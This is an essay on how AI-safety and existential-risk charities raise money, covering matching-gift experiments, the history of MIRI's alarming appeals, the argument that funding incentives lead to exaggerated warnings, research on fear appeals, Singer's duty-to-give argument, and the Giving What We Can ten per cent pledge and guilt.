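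The matching offer also varied between letters. For each dollar given, the matching donor would add $1, $2 or $3. The maximum match was $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 or unstated, and the suggested gift was equal to the recipient's largest previous gift, or 25 or 50 per cent higher. The offer made people 22 per cent more likely to give, but the average gift was slightly smaller, so revenue per letter rose by 19 per cent, not counting the matching money.

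The more generous matches worked no better than the dollar-for-dollar one. If people respond to matching as a bargain, larger matches should work better, because a donor can bring the charity $100 by giving $25 with a $3-for-$1 match, but has to give $50 with a dollar-for-dollar match. The recipients seem to have responded to the existence of a match and hardly at all to its size.

The offer may also have worked partly through urgency. The reply card with the match had a message in capital letters that now was the time to give and that people should not lose the match. The other card had a large logo in its place, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the matching money from the effect of telling people to hurry. The offer raised revenue by 55 per cent in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and barely changed it in the others.

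Later results are mixed. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011, *Small matches and charitable giving*) wrote to nearly 20,000 previous donors to a charity and found only weak evidence that matching helped. Some versions hurt donations, for example when the letter suggested a gift as high as $75 and the match added less than a dollar for each dollar given. Lightcone's match also added less than a dollar per dollar, though Lightcone told its donors much more about what their money would do.

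A recent review of many experiments is more favourable to matching. *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, by Clochard, Imai and colleagues, compares matches with rebates, which return part of a gift to the donor. A dollar-for-dollar match and a 50 per cent rebate both let a donor provide $100 for $50, so in theory they should work equally well. The review estimated that a 1 per cent fall in the cost of giving raises donations by 2.44 per cent under matching but only 0.73 per cent under rebates, though the difference was smaller outside the laboratory. An earlier version, based on 33 studies, put the figures at 1.98 and 0.87 per cent and found some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

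Matching may also just bring gifts forward. Karlan and List describe an experiment by Stephan Meier on students in Zurich. A 50 per cent match made students more likely to give at first, but afterwards those who had been offered the match gave less than those who had not. A charity that judged its drive by the total on the last day would miss this later effect.

Karlan and List also describe a test in which Daniel Rondeau and List sent 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Announcing that someone had already given money worked well, and offering a dollar-for-dollar match worked less well, although the results were too imprecise to be sure of the difference. This suggests that a charity with a large donor could simply announce the gift, without claiming that the money depends on other people giving.

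## Alarm in the appeals and the incentive to exaggerate

A match or a deadline can hurry people who already want to give, but many of these donors give because the danger worries them. The danger described in the appeals has changed a great deal. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted money to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because he thought something else would otherwise kill everyone first. In 2025 the organisation he founded wanted money to stop anyone from building it.

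### The early forecasts

The earlier threat was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) feared that wars fought with it could wipe out humanity, and thought the way to avoid this was to create smarter-than-human AI first. He set 2010 as the target date, said 2005 would be better, and warned against counting on a delay until 2020. He proposed a nonprofit, partly so that supporters would have an obvious place to send money, and hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of it.

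He had made other forecasts with dates. In 1999, when he was about 20, he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of survival and expected a nanotechnology war before 2015. In 1996, he had calculated that the singularity would occur in 2021, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. In October 2000, the institute estimated that its own AI would overtake humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. None of these events happened by the forecast dates.

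The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel collected several such predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who had studied the subject for a long time. Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He later wrote that he should have either defended his claim about deference more explicitly or dropped it.

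Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, and judging him only by what he believed at 20 would be harsh. But one of Garfinkel's examples comes from a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that could reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him, he thought it at least plausible that economic output could then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. This record is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's predicted dates and his confidence, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since AI has become far more capable since Garfinkel wrote.

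### From hope to "lethal"

By 2004 the Singularity Institute no longer wanted to rush. In its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), it asked for money to pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI. The institute said it could not responsibly begin building anything until the theory was far enough along.

MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) was a cheerful appeal. Its AI news was that IBM's computer Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and its main testimonial came from Thiel, who praised the institute as "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". The appeal contained much more about conferences and papers than about death.

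The appeals before and after it were graver. Kaj's post *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* carried the December 2010 appeal, in which Tallinn warned that humanity had "only one shot" at getting the transition to smarter machines right. A year later, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011) quoted him again, predicting that machines would replace humans as the dominant species this century. He concluded that nobody could overestimate the importance of the institute's work.

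In its 2025 appeal, MIRI quoted from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They added, "We are not exaggerating for effect." MIRI told donors that the default outcome was lethal but the situation was not hopeless, because nobody had yet built such an AI and humanity could still stop.

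Unlike the forecasts of 2000, this one has no date. It is also conditional, so it could turn out false only if somebody built a superintelligence in this way and people survived. A sceptic may notice that the organisation has changed its mind about what will kill everyone and still asks for donations to prevent it. But the change meant admitting that its original plan could have caused the catastrophe, which a group that cared only about income might have avoided.

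Other groups raised money in 2025 with hardly any alarm. Forethought presented a budget of $4.1 million, or $5.1 million if it expanded, and a list of research topics that included AI-assisted coups and the governance of space. It gave no probability of disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk works on risks of suffering on an enormous scale, which some people consider worse than extinction, but its appeal was mostly about research and staffing. The center reported that its executive director had stepped down in January, that its research director had left in August and that departures had significantly affected its community work.

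The calm tone doesn't mean these groups think little is at stake, since they were addressing people who mostly knew the arguments already, whereas MIRI's main work was now to alarm the public. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, relies on other people's authority, telling donors in *Help us mitigate AI risks* that experts and well-known people have likened the danger to nuclear war or a pandemic.

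### The incentive argument

Critics often answer such warnings by pointing to what the people giving them stand to gain. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some groups depend on donors who worry about extinction.
2. When people worry more, these groups receive more money, and their staff gain jobs and influence.
3. People tend to believe and say what benefits them, often without noticing.
4. These groups therefore probably rate the danger higher than they would if they had nothing to gain.
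5. Listeners should therefore discount their estimates.

People who study AI and decide that the danger is small will often find something else to work on. Even if they are all honest, those who stay would then be more worried, on average, than the whole group that looked into the question.

The best-known version comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion in funding to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. She describes the result as a top-down "inflated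 ecosystem" rather than a grassroots movement.

Technology executives have also criticized the alarm. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among the insiders who blamed incendiary talk from "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail thrown at the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. This complaint is about the effects of alarm, so it could be fair even if every warning were true. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, published in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, extends the incentive argument to journalists. It objects that the Tarbell Center, which funds reporting on AI, pays an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports.

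Weiss-Blatt's map shows where the money came from, but it can't show that the money produced the beliefs. Tallinn looked for a rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and supported the institute. Donors like him may simply be funding people who already agree with them.

Sacks's evidence is weaker still. He cited polling in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides the reach of American philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If donors' money had created the distrust, extinction would probably be much more prominent among these fears.

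### Do the facts fit the motive?

Some people have accepted low pay or risked their wealth because of their alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI eventually let him keep them. Some of the Singularity Institute's early researchers worked for room, board and a small stipend. Such choices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong, and a small group can reward its members with status when it can't pay them much.

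MIRI also told donors that it would make no net income from the book, because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it brought in. This rebuts the claim that the book was a way to make money from sales, but not the incentive argument, since MIRI listed the book's success among its achievements when it asked for $6 million.

The timing of the forecasts fits this argument less well. Yudkowsky made several of his most extreme forecasts before there was an institute to fund. In April 2022, he announced in an essay that humanity was almost certain to die and could hope only to "die with dignity". MIRI had recently received very large gifts and was not holding public fundraisers. Despair is also a poor way to raise money. If money were driving the estimates, they should describe a danger that is terrifying but that donors can still help prevent. MIRI's message in 2025 was closer to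 that, though its staff might also have honestly reached that view after a few years of growing public concern.

People with no such interest share some of the worry. In the February 2011 interview (GiveWell, 2011), Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that the institute deserved donations. Most AI researchers don't live on donations from worried people. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a large survey in which AI researchers gave non-negligible probabilities to extremely bad outcomes as well as extremely good ones.

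Ordinary Americans are not complacent either. In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the median answer in one online sample was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause within 100 years. The median was the same in another sample in March 2024, after much publicity about AI. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. It also reports a median of 15 per cent in a Chinese sample, though the difference from the first American sample could have been chance.

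AI companies seem to have the opposite incentive, since fear may bring regulation. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. In 2016, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, nevertheless signed a public statement on extinction risk. His signature is better evidence than a fundraiser's because it was awkward for his employer.

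Others think predicting doom is good for business. *The doomsday mirage* (2026), published in the student newspaper The Observer, argues that technology companies use talk of extinction to make AI seem too powerful to regulate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Obsolete's article accuses Altman of dropping his fears once they became inconvenient. Executives may well say whatever suits them at the time, but if a company's alarm and its reassurance both count as proof of greed, the theory doesn't predict what the company will say next.

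Individuals can also have conflicting interests. Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded much of the work that critics call alarmist, and both were early investors in Anthropic. Sacks, too, now has an organisation to fund, because he has since launched a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums for political campaigning.

### How much to discount a warning

A motive affects how much a warning tells the listener. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some new danger is serious. An independent group would warn her 90 per cent of the time if it was serious and 30 per cent of the time if it wasn't. After a warning, she should put the chance at

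0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 per cent

Now suppose the group needs worried donors and would warn her 80 per cent of the time even if the danger was not serious. The same calculation gives 11 per cent. If the group would warn her equally often either way, she learns nothing and stays at 10 per cent. Its motive to exaggerate gives her no reason to go below 10 per cent unless it makes the group more likely to warn her about dangers that aren't serious than about those that are.

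The discount should be largest when Ruth has to take somebody's word. If the director of her nonprofit says that, after years of study, he judges the risk to be 40 per cent, his interests and past forecasts matter a lot, because she can't check the number. If he gives her an experiment that anyone can repeat, they matter much less. Appeals about extinction usually contain both kinds of claim. Ruth should discount the probabilities more heavily, and do the same with reassuring probabilities from AI companies.

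### Does fear persuade?

The incentive argument also assumes that frightening people works, and in general it does, modestly. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants, mostly from studies of health and safety messages. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. With an effect of that size, a typical person who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

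In studies that compared several levels of fear, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, with a margin of error of about ±0.29). Messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. They also worked better when they recommended something people had to do only once. By analogy, fear might be more useful for getting a single donation than for getting monthly ones.

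Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were more sceptical. They accepted only studies that varied the threat and the efficacy statement independently and measured what people did, and found six. In these studies, a threat changed behaviour only when people also had good reason to think they could do something about it, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. Six studies are not many, but fundraisers care about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine.

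This is a problem for appeals about extinction, because donors have so little direct control over the remedy. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans how far various actors could reduce the risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.78, nonprofits 3.90 and typical citizens 3.04. MIRI's assurance that humanity can still stop may persuade Ruth that governments could act, but she also has to believe that her $100 would make them more likely to act.

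Arguments about AI can change people's minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a Harvard event with a talk and discussion, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The people least familiar with the subject moved most. The audience had chosen to attend, however, and some may have returned to their old estimates soon afterwards. AI experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that their concern rose only slightly after they read texts on AI safety, and the rise could have been due to chance.

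### How people weigh extinction

Many appeals assume that extinction is uniquely bad. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether the public agrees, using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked the last as the worst, but the researchers also asked whether the difference was larger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who cares mainly about the people killed will choose the first difference, while someone who cares mainly about the lost future will choose the second.

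Other participants read altered versions. The table gives the percentage who thought the second gap was larger, among those who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44 | 35 |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50 | 39 |
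| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77 | 67 |

Of the 28 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 24 chose the second gap in the basic version. The people who write these appeals may therefore find that choice obvious when most of their readers don't. Describing a wonderful future had the largest effect on the public, which suggests that hopeful appeals may do more than frightening ones to make extinction seem uniquely bad. But participants had to take that future as given, which a fundraiser can't promise.

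People's answers also depend on whether they are asked to compare extinction with other issues. Coleman and colleagues found that 63 per cent of Americans, when asked about extinction alone, agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. A fundraising appeal normally presents its cause alone, so readers may agree with it and still prefer to give to another cause.

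The researchers then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median probability at which they thought extinction should become the top priority, from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave it no higher priority than the control group did. In another experiment, people received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the control group. Calculations like Salamon's may therefore persuade far fewer people than their authors expect.

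None of these experiments measured donations. No published experiment seems to have compared donations after an alarming appeal about extinction with donations after a calm one. MIRI's alarming drive of 2025 was its largest, but MIRI also had a bestselling book and a matching grant, and the public was far more interested in AI than in earlier years. A single charity of this kind would struggle to run a proper test, because if 350 donors responded to two equally good letters, chance alone would often make one look 10 per cent better.

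## The duty to give, the ten per cent pledge and guilt

An alarming appeal may bring in a single gift, but a moral duty to give lasts longer. If it is wrong this month to keep money that could prevent a disaster, it will usually be wrong next month too. The best-known argument for such a duty was about famine, and effective altruists later extended it to extinction.

### The drowning child

In November 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food, shelter and medical care. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people in rich countries ought to give far more to help them. In its milder form, the argument goes like this:

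1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. If people can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death with money they would otherwise spend on things of no moral significance, such as new clothes when the old ones are still warm.
4. They therefore ought to give that money away, and it is wrong not to.

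Singer's example for the second step is a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past ought to wade in, even though it means getting muddy. He thought it made no moral difference if the victim was thousands of miles away, or if millions of other people could also help. He concluded that giving to famine relief was a duty rather than an act of generosity, and that people who didn't give were doing something wrong.

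Singer also defended a stronger principle, that people should prevent bad things unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. They might then have to keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved.

Most people never come across a drowning child, but world poverty is always there, so the study guide *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* considers an endless line of ponds with a child drowning in each. Ruining one suit is a small sacrifice, but a person who stopped at every pond would have no time for anything else. The guide proposes adding up the small sacrifices and asking whether the total is morally significant. This test leaves room for friends, children and hobbies, but would still require most people to give much more than they do. It doesn't determine exactly how much is enough.

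### From famine to extinction

The second step of the argument stays the same when the disaster is extinction. The first is easy to establish, since extinction would kill everyone alive. The third is much harder, because nobody can measure how much a donation lowers the risk. The study guide argues that uncertainty doesn't cancel the duty, just as a passer-by should wade into a pond for a child who might only be playing if the chance of a rescue is high enough to justify the sacrifice.

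The strength of the duty therefore depends on how many lives a donation is estimated to save. If it costs $5,000 to save a life, the $5 spent on a coffee could have saved a thousandth of a life. If Salamon was right that a dollar saves eight lives, it could have saved 40. Donors who believed her figure and accepted Singer's principle would find it hard to justify buying anything they didn't need. A donor who thought the institute made no difference would have no duty to support it, but might still have a duty to buy malaria nets.

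What other people give also matters. Singer rejected the excuse that £5 from everyone would be enough, since most people were giving nothing. But he accepted that if others had already given, later donors had to give only what was still needed. Ruth has much less of a duty to give $100 to her nonprofit if Moskovitz is about to fill the gap in its budget, although she might owe the money to another group.

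### Money as a measure of caring

Singer argued that people who don't give are doing wrong. In *Money: The Unit of Caring* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that people who are never willing to spend money on a cause don't care about it.

Yudkowsky's main example is a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen. The lawyer could instead work an extra hour and use the pay to hire someone to work there for five. He wrote that using money to employ full-time specialists is "what grownups do" when they want to get something done. He made exceptions for people who can't easily trade time for money, and for volunteers who need contact with the work to stay motivated. But he thought that people who would spend $5 on a burrito but not on a cause cared more about the burrito.

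The economics is mostly sensible, but the conclusion about caring holds only if people think their donations would help. Someone can care about extinction and still doubt that a particular group will prevent it. One reader imagined two charities that make the same appeal to save the world, one of which spends everything it receives on sending out more appeals. A person who refuses to give to either until they can tell them apart isn't showing indifference.

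The essay doesn't mention the Singularity Institute, which employed Yudkowsky and depended on donations. When a reader objected to moralising with an ulterior motive, Yudkowsky replied that an open motive was fine and that people who didn't trust him could give elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2012, commenters linked to the essay in at least four LessWrong threads about raising money for the institute. Readers who accept the essay's argument can't refuse to give without thinking worse of themselves, so they feel pressure to donate even when nobody else is present.

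### The ten per cent pledge

Giving What We Can, which asks people to promise part of their income to effective charities, started its pledge in 2009. In *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the organisation describes Singer's essay as very influential in inspiring the modern effective giving movement. The pledge at first committed people to helping those in the developing world. In late 2014, after much discussion, the organisation opened it to all causes, so a donation to an AI safety group could count.

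People who take the Giving What We Can pledge promise to give "at least ten percent of what I earn" to the groups that will do the most good for other people with it (Wise, 2017, *Clarifying the Giving What We Can pledge*). They make the promise "freely, openly, and sincerely", and it lasts "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire".

The ten per cent pledge is less strict than it sounds. According to *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can pledge*, the tenth is a share of lifetime income and doesn't have to come out of every year's pay. Students don't have to give away loans or money from their families. Giving What We Can's *How do I calculate my pledge if I'm a student?* calls it conventional for students to give at least 1 per cent of their spending money. EA Funds' *Pledge Information* is stricter, saying that the spirit of the pledge "requires" this of both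 students and the unemployed. The pledge is not a legal contract, and people can resign from it.

Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* listed these options and numbers in September 2026:

| Pledge | What people promise | Pledgers |
|---|---|---|
| Trial Pledge | A share they choose, for six months to five years | 1,650 |
| 10% Pledge | At least 10 per cent of income until retirement | 11,222 |
| Further Pledge | Everything above an allowance they choose, until retirement | 22 |

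The organisation's long-term goal is a million pledgers, and it says openly that it wants to change what people consider normal. Pledgers can display a small orange diamond next to their names on social media. Giving What We Can reports in *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) that booths at effective altruism conferences and partnerships with other organisations brought in about 30 per cent of new pledges in 2025. Singer would probably approve, since he thought what people give depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. But people might find it awkward to say no at a booth when they are among friends and possible employers.

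### How many people keep it

Giving What We Can asks pledgers to record their donations but doesn't require it. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to about ten years of these records. The percentage of pledgers who record any donation t years after pledging is roughly

27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52ᵗ

This gives 59 per cent in the first year, 44 per cent a year later and 29 per cent after five years, with little change after that.

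The others may be giving without recording it, so the organisation surveyed people who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only a tenth replied, and slightly over half of them had given. The researchers then contacted some who hadn't replied, and none of those who answered could say definitely that they had given to highly effective charities that year. If the rest were like this second group, only about 5 per cent of all non-recorders gave, and about 40 per cent of all pledgers did. If the rest were like the first group, a little over two thirds of all pledgers gave.

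The lower figure is more plausible, because people who have kept a promise are more likely to answer questions about it. Even that figure includes people who gave less than a tenth. But most people in the follow-up said they intended to give later or had no income at the time, so some who gave nothing in 2023 may still keep the pledge, which covers their whole working lives.

More recent reports are not much more encouraging. In February 2026, Giving What We Can said that it could directly see the donations of only about 30 per cent of its pledgers. It had weak evidence that many of the others weren't keeping the pledge, and even weaker evidence that many were. Its *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, found that pledgers drop out faster than Giving What We Can had estimated, though those who stay give more over time.

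Whitfield also estimated how much of the money the organisation could take credit for. The average pledger will give about $100,000 by retirement, of which about $53,000 remains after leaving out unrecorded gifts and giving less weight to later ones. Whitfield then added 14 per cent for gifts that nobody records, counted the 77 per cent that goes to highly effective charities, and counted only the third that people would not have given without Giving What We Can:

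$53,445 × 1.14 × 0.77 × 0.33 ≈ $15,000

People find it hard to know what they would have given without the pledge, but if their answers are about right, most of the money comes from people who would have given it anyway. For them the pledge is more like a record of their intentions than a source of pressure.

### Objections to the pledge

At the end of 2016, effective altruists had a long argument online about whether the pledge was a good idea. One complaint was that everyone promises the same percentage. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, giving up a tenth lowers everyone's well-being by the same amount, because the change in log income is always log(0.9). But someone on $30,000 a year gives $3,000, while someone on $300,000 gives $30,000. The rich should therefore give a larger share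 if the aim is to raise a given sum with as little hardship as possible.

Defenders answered that 10 per cent is only the minimum. One said he had pledged 20 per cent, and others had taken the Further Pledge. That answer is fair for rich people who choose to give more, but it doesn't help people for whom 10 per cent is too much. A single round number may still be useful because people can remember it and compare their giving with it.

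A second complaint was that people were making a lifelong promise too young. The critic who began the argument recalled that about half of pledgers had been students when they signed. Effective altruism was only a few years old, and its ideas about where to give were changing quickly. A 20-year-old who pledges until 65 can't foresee what children, debts and opinions they will have. The average age at pledging is now about 30, and people can try a lower percentage first. According to Giving What We Can, people who take the full pledge after a trial are much more likely to keep it. The trial may help them judge what they can afford, or it may just attract more careful people.

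The pledge may also be a poor fit for people who work directly on a problem. The critic's example was a member of the US Congress on $174,000 a year. A 0.1 per cent improvement in how the member votes might be worth more than the $17,400 given under the pledge, so any time spent on giving could be a waste. One calculation in the discussion valued the improvement at about $1 million, and another at about $40,000. Defenders replied that choosing a charity takes very little time if one trusts an evaluator such as GiveWell. That reply addresses the time spent on giving better than it addresses the loss of money that busy people could use to buy themselves time.

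For people in AI safety, the difficulty is often that they have already given up salary to do the work. If Ruth left a $150,000 job to work for her nonprofit at $90,000, she would give up $60,000 a year. None of that would count as a donation under the pledge, and she would still have promised ten per cent of her new salary, or $9,000 a year. A commenter suggested a pledge to spend a set number of hours a year working out how to do the most good, and to publish the results. This would fit more kinds of work, but it would be harder to count, and a person could keep the promise without helping anyone.

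### Constantin's criticism

The mathematician Sarah Constantin thought the replies in this argument were worse than the pledge. In *EA Has A Lying Problem* (2017), she quoted Ben Todd, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Todd had written that none of the criticisms were new to him, and that answering them in public took a lot of effort and might not be the best use of time. He thought it made sense to "run critical posts past the organisation concerned before posting". Constantin took this to mean that he didn't want to answer criticism and would prefer people not to make it in public.

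Robert Wiblin, the director of research, had written that people should "use the interpretation of the pledge that produces the best outcome". He compared it to marriage, a lifelong promise that people sometimes end. He thought a looser reading would attract more people, and he suspected that people on the autism spectrum took promises more literally than others. Constantin found this insulting to autistic people and to anyone who keeps their word. Giving What We Can had itself described the pledge as an oath, to be made "with every expectation of keeping it".

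She thought both men were treating the public as people to recruit rather than as equals to persuade. She distinguished cooperative marketing, which tells people something they can use, from exploitative marketing, which profits from their weaknesses. She admitted that these were informal comments and that most discussion among effective altruists was respectful and open to criticism.

Todd and Wiblin both have a reasonable defence. Todd had also written that the problem might be a failure of communication and that he might be wrong about the best use of time. Asking an organisation for its answer before publishing can make criticism more accurate, as long as the critic stays free to publish. Wiblin's comparison with marriage is fair, since few people think a divorced person must have been lying at the wedding. He also said he didn't want anyone to feel compelled to do something they thought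 was morally wrong. In February 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then ran Giving What We Can, published Wise's answers to questions about the pledge and updated its website.

"Lying" is too strong a word for this, because neither man had said anything false about the pledge. But Constantin was right that a charity can benefit from the ambiguity if outsiders think the pledge is a binding promise while insiders treat it as a statement of intent. Defenders of Giving What We Can answer that its website only states how many people have taken the pledge, but in September 2026 its page also invited readers to join the 11,222 individuals "who are living up to their values". Many of them had probably given nothing to highly effective charities in a typical year, according to the organisation's own evidence.

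### Whether guilt helps

Guilt has long been part of the response to Singer's argument. The philosopher James Rachels wrote in 1981 that one felt guilt as well as intellectual interest, according to Wikipedia's article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. On LessWrong in 2010, a user called Roko wrote about the "altruist's burden" of paying privately for everyone's survival. In some people, guilt becomes scrupulosity, a persistent and distressing worry about failing a moral standard. An argument with no clear stopping point is especially hard on them, and when the cause is extinction, they can never see that the danger has passed, as they could after rescuing the drowning child in Singer's example.

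Soares, who ran MIRI for years, argued in his essay series *Replacing Guilt* that guilt is useful mainly as a threat that never has to be carried out. In his view, people who feel guilty about the same thing again and again suffer without changing their behaviour. He wanted them to act because they cared about the result, and to stop using the word "should" to push themselves.

Julia Wise, who answered the questions about the pledge, has described crying as a young woman because the price of a candy apple could have gone towards a malaria net. She and her husband later decided in advance how much to give, so she no longer had to weigh every small purchase against somebody's life. She wrote that effective altruism needed people who could give cheerfully rather than people who had made themselves miserable.

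Ajeya Cotra, who worked for years at Open Philanthropy, thinks this kind of advice avoids the main question. In *The missing mood about EA guilt*, she writes that she works well over 40 hours a week out of a sense of moral obligation, that guilt makes her more productive, and that she would have chosen an easier life without it. She accepts that some people would achieve more with less guilt, but doubts that people who say this have checked whether it is true of the person they are advising.

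Her deeper objection is about consistency. People who oppose guilt over donations still expect others to feel guilty about hitting their children or stealing from customers. They must therefore think that failing to do as much good as possible is not wrong in the same way, and Cotra wants them to say so. She compares the guilty altruist to a Catholic priest who struggles with celibacy. A friend could support him in keeping his vows, or tell him that Catholicism is false and he should leave, but it would be odd to tell him only that he would be more productive if he stopped worrying.

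This is a good reply to anyone who accepts Singer's argument and objects only to the unpleasant feeling. But one can accept a duty and still think severe guilt is out of proportion. The study guide on *Peter Singer's 'Famine, Affluence, and Morality'* makes this distinction. Saving a distant child may be just as important as saving one in front of you, but walking past the pond shows a far more shocking lack of concern than failing to donate, because distant suffering is easier to overlook. So a person who doesn't donate may be making a serious moral mistake without deserving the guilt of someone who watched a child drown.

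How guilty someone feels should also depend on how likely the money was to help. If Ruth refuses to give $100 to a project with an unknown chance of reducing the risk of extinction, she has not knowingly let anyone die.

A fixed promise can reduce guilt by setting a limit. A commenter on Scott Alexander's *A Modest Proposal* reports that Alexander now thinks most people should commit to giving at least 10 per cent and then feel fine about spending the rest as they like. Singer's argument gives no reason to stop at 10 per cent in particular, but a fixed share is easier to live with than reconsidering every cup of coffee.

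### Duty or opportunity

Many organisers of effective altruism groups avoid the question of duty and present giving as an opportunity. In *Excited Altruism* (2013), a GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky said that he gave because he found it exciting to do so much good, not because he felt obliged. The practical advice for organisers is to explain how much a donation can achieve without accusing anyone. Giving What We Can mostly does this, telling readers of its pledge page that they can do 100 times more good by choosing the best charities, and that together "we can do incredible things".

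This probably makes meetings more pleasant, and it makes refusing easier, since people who pass up an opportunity have done nothing wrong. It is honest if the organiser sees giving as optional. But an organiser who privately agrees with Singer, and talks about excitement only because guilt drives recruits away, is hiding the main reason to give. Cotra suspects something similar of people who advise against guilt. She says she has rarely heard an effective altruist admit to thinking the duty isn't real, because their audience would react badly.

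### What it costs to say no

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier used a door-to-door fundraising drive in the suburbs of Chicago to put a dollar value on the discomfort of refusing to give. They reasoned that people who enjoy giving will try to be at home when a fundraiser visits, while people who give only because they dislike saying no will try to be out.

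The fundraisers visited several thousand households for either a local children's hospital or a less familiar research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the door the day before that gave the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box they could tick to ask not to be disturbed.

The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 per cent. When the flyer included the box, donations fell by 28 to 42 per cent. Most of the lost donations were under $10, apparently because many small donors gave to end an awkward conversation.

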